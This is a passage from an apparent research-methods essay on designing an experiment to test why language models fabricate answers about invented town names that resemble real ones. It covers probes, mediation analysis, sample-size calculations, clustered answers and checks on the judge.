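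Some details would match by chance, because many English towns have a market or a medieval church. Researchers would therefore compare the same details with the real towns whose names are closest to other invented names. Suppose 30% of details are true of the name's own closest town and 12% are true of the others. The difference of 18 percentage points would be the estimate of borrowing. If a name has six neighbours, the comparison should also use six towns, since more towns give more chances of a match.

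The comparison towns should come from the same region. Names ending in "-by" are most common in the north and east of England, where Vikings settled, so a model might place Oskerby there without drawing on any particular town. Words inside a name can also suggest details. If a model's description of Brightmere includes a lake, that detail probably comes from "mere", an old word for a lake, rather than from Brighton.

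Borrowed details would be direct evidence that a similar name had shaped the answer. As with dotenv-vault-lite, they wouldn't prove that the similar name also caused the model to answer. The evidence for that would be much stronger if fabrication also increased with resemblance and most of the additional fabrications contained borrowed details. For example, if models fabricated answers for about 50% of middling names and 40% of far ones, fabrications with borrowed details should account for most of the extra 10 points.

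### What each view predicts

The table shows what to expect if each view were the whole explanation. In practice, more than one could be partly right.

| Comparison | Familiarity view | Ordinary-name view | Question-and-training view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling or far, both well formed | more fabrication about middling names | no difference | no difference |
| One edit or middling | more substitution and less fabrication at one edit | less fabrication only if the edit looks like an error | no difference |
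| Many neighbours or few | more fabrication with many | no difference | no difference |
| Famous or obscure nearest town | famous: more correction at one edit, more fabrication at middling distance | no difference | no difference |
| Well formed or malformed, equally close | little difference | more fabrication if well formed | no difference |
| County or mayor | little difference | little difference | much more fabrication about counties |
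| Existence assumed or asked about | little difference | little difference | more fabrication if assumed |
| Borrowed details | common, and linked to more fabrication | possible, but not linked to more fabrication | possible, but not linked to more fabrication |

The familiarity view allows for an inverted U in fabrication rates, in which a model corrects the closest names, fabricates about middling ones and abstains more often on far ones. Suppose the rates were 25%, 50% and 35%. Comparing only the closest and farthest names would suggest that resemblance reduces fabrication. Researchers should therefore plan to test the closest names against middling ones and, separately, middling names against far ones.

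Results for real entities make the low rate for the closest names plausible. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models the same factual questions using different names for the same subject. Misspellings and similar errors sometimes changed whether the answer was correct, but less often than alternative names and abbreviations did. Models can therefore often recall facts about a subject when its name is misspelled, though not reliably.

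### Measuring and changing the familiarity signal

The internal half of the experiment requires open-weight models. Researchers would train a probe on famous and obscure real towns, leaving out invented names so that the probe couldn't learn what they look like. They would then read the probe's score at the last token of each invented name and check whether the score rises with the name's resemblance to real ones.

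The next step is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of resemblance passes through the familiarity signal:

effect through the signal = a × b

Here a is how much resemblance raises the signal, and b is how much fabrication rises with the signal among equally close names. For example, suppose middling names have a signal 0.5 standard deviations higher than far names (a = 0.5) and lead to 10 points more fabrication. If b is 8 points per standard deviation, the signal accounts for 0.5 × 8 = 4 of the 10 points.

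That estimate could be wrong if something else raises both the signal and fabrication. To test for this, researchers would pair each middling name with a far name that looks equally ordinary. At the last token of the middling name, they would set the signal to the value for its paired far name and leave the rest of the internal state unchanged. If the estimate is right, the gap should shrink from 10 points to about 6. Raising the signal for the far names should increase fabrication about them, and equally large changes in random directions should have little effect.

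*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* calls for this kind of evidence to follow up its steering experiment, through either a mediation analysis or changes to the prompt alone, on entities that researchers hadn't used to find the direction.

Comparing internal states across prompts, as Tuomi did, could also reveal borrowing before it appears in an answer. If the states for Wrighton yielded "Sussex" or "pier" and those for Oskerby yielded only pieces of its own name, the model would probably be retrieving facts about Brighton.

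### How many names the experiment needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and test at a two-sided 5% level. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the standard normal curve. The number of names needed to detect a correlation r is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For r = 0.2, about the size of the correlation in PHANTOMBENCH, atanh(r) is 0.203 and n is 194. Smaller correlations need many more names. If adjusting for name probability reduced the correlation to 0.14, the experiment would need 399 names, and at 0.09 it would need 967.

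To compare two fabrication rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of names in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 40% and 50%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 names per group, assuming one main comparison. If researchers tested all four properties and divided the 5% significance level among them, they would need about 547 per group.

The one-edit and middling names form 16 combinations: two distances, many or few neighbours, a famous or obscure nearest town, and a well-formed or malformed name. With 49 names in each combination, each distance would have 392 names. Adding 392 far names, half of them well formed, would bring the total to 1,176.

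This is enough to compare distances overall, but the best test between the familiarity and ordinary-name views uses only well-formed names. That test would compare 196 middling names with 196 far ones, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would require twice as many well-formed names, bringing the experiment's total to 1,764. England may not have enough famous towns for this, so researchers might have to include other countries.

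### Why more questions don't replace more names

Asking 20 questions about Wrighton doesn't provide 20 independent tests of resemblance. If the model has confused Wrighton with Brighton, it will probably do so in many of its answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula from survey research for this problem. With k answers per name and a correlation of ρ between answers about the same name,

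effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + ρ(k − 1))

For example, 20 answers about each of 100 names make 2,000 answers. If ρ is 0.5, they provide only as much information as 190 independent answers, and asking more questions about the same names could not raise that number above 200.

Ignoring such groups can make results look far too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a reading test with several questions about each passage and found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

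Repeating the same question helps up to a point by averaging out the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

The analysis should therefore calculate one fabrication rate per name, or resample whole names with all their answers. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this kind of resampling. The analysis should also group names made from the same real town's name, such as Wrighton and Brightxn.

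The combinations with 49 names each are too small to analyse separately with the usual methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against standard confidence intervals for samples of fewer than a few hundred.

Generalising from a few models to all models raises a similar problem. *GYROval* warns that, with 11 to 20 models, a test at the 5% level may give false positives 8% to 12% of the time, so a small study should report each model separately.

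### Checking the judge

A language model would have to judge the responses, since there would be thousands of them. Such judges can usually tell answers from refusals. Even matching responses against a fixed list of refusal phrases gave the same result as Lu and colleagues' judge on 96% of 24,000 responses. Finer distinctions are harder. When Jung and Gonen sorted responses into six types, the judge's average agreement with people was moderate (a kappa of 0.42), but people agreed with one another no better (0.41).

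The judge could also make the same mistake as the model it is judging, reading Wrighton as Brighton and accepting a silent substitution as a correct answer. Researchers should give the judge both names and tell it that Wrighton doesn't exist. They should also search the responses for the real town with the most similar name. Two people who don't know which group each name belongs to should label a sample of responses, and researchers should report the judge's accuracy separately for close and far names.

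Even errors that affect all groups equally make a real difference look smaller. With the error rates from Dasu and colleagues' check (93% of hallucinations caught, 5% of other responses wrongly flagged), a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 8.8, and each group would need about 500 names instead of 385.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, a judge that assessed factual accuracy marked about 88% of explicit refusals as correct. The judge in this experiment should therefore decide which of the four outcomes occurred before checking individual details.

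### Rare real places as controls

A model that abstains on Wrighton may have detected that the town doesn't exist, or it may abstain on every unfamiliar place. To tell these apart, researchers would ask the same questions about small real places such as Wighton. In Jung and Gonen's results, the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

The real places should match the invented ones on token count, name probability and distance to the nearest well-known town. People should also rate both groups for how natural they sound. Jung and Gonen's raters gave invented entities an average specificity score of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for rare real ones.

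These controls would also test whether resemblance causes errors about real places. If a model's description of Wighton includes a pier and a royal palace, the model is probably confusing the village with Brighton.
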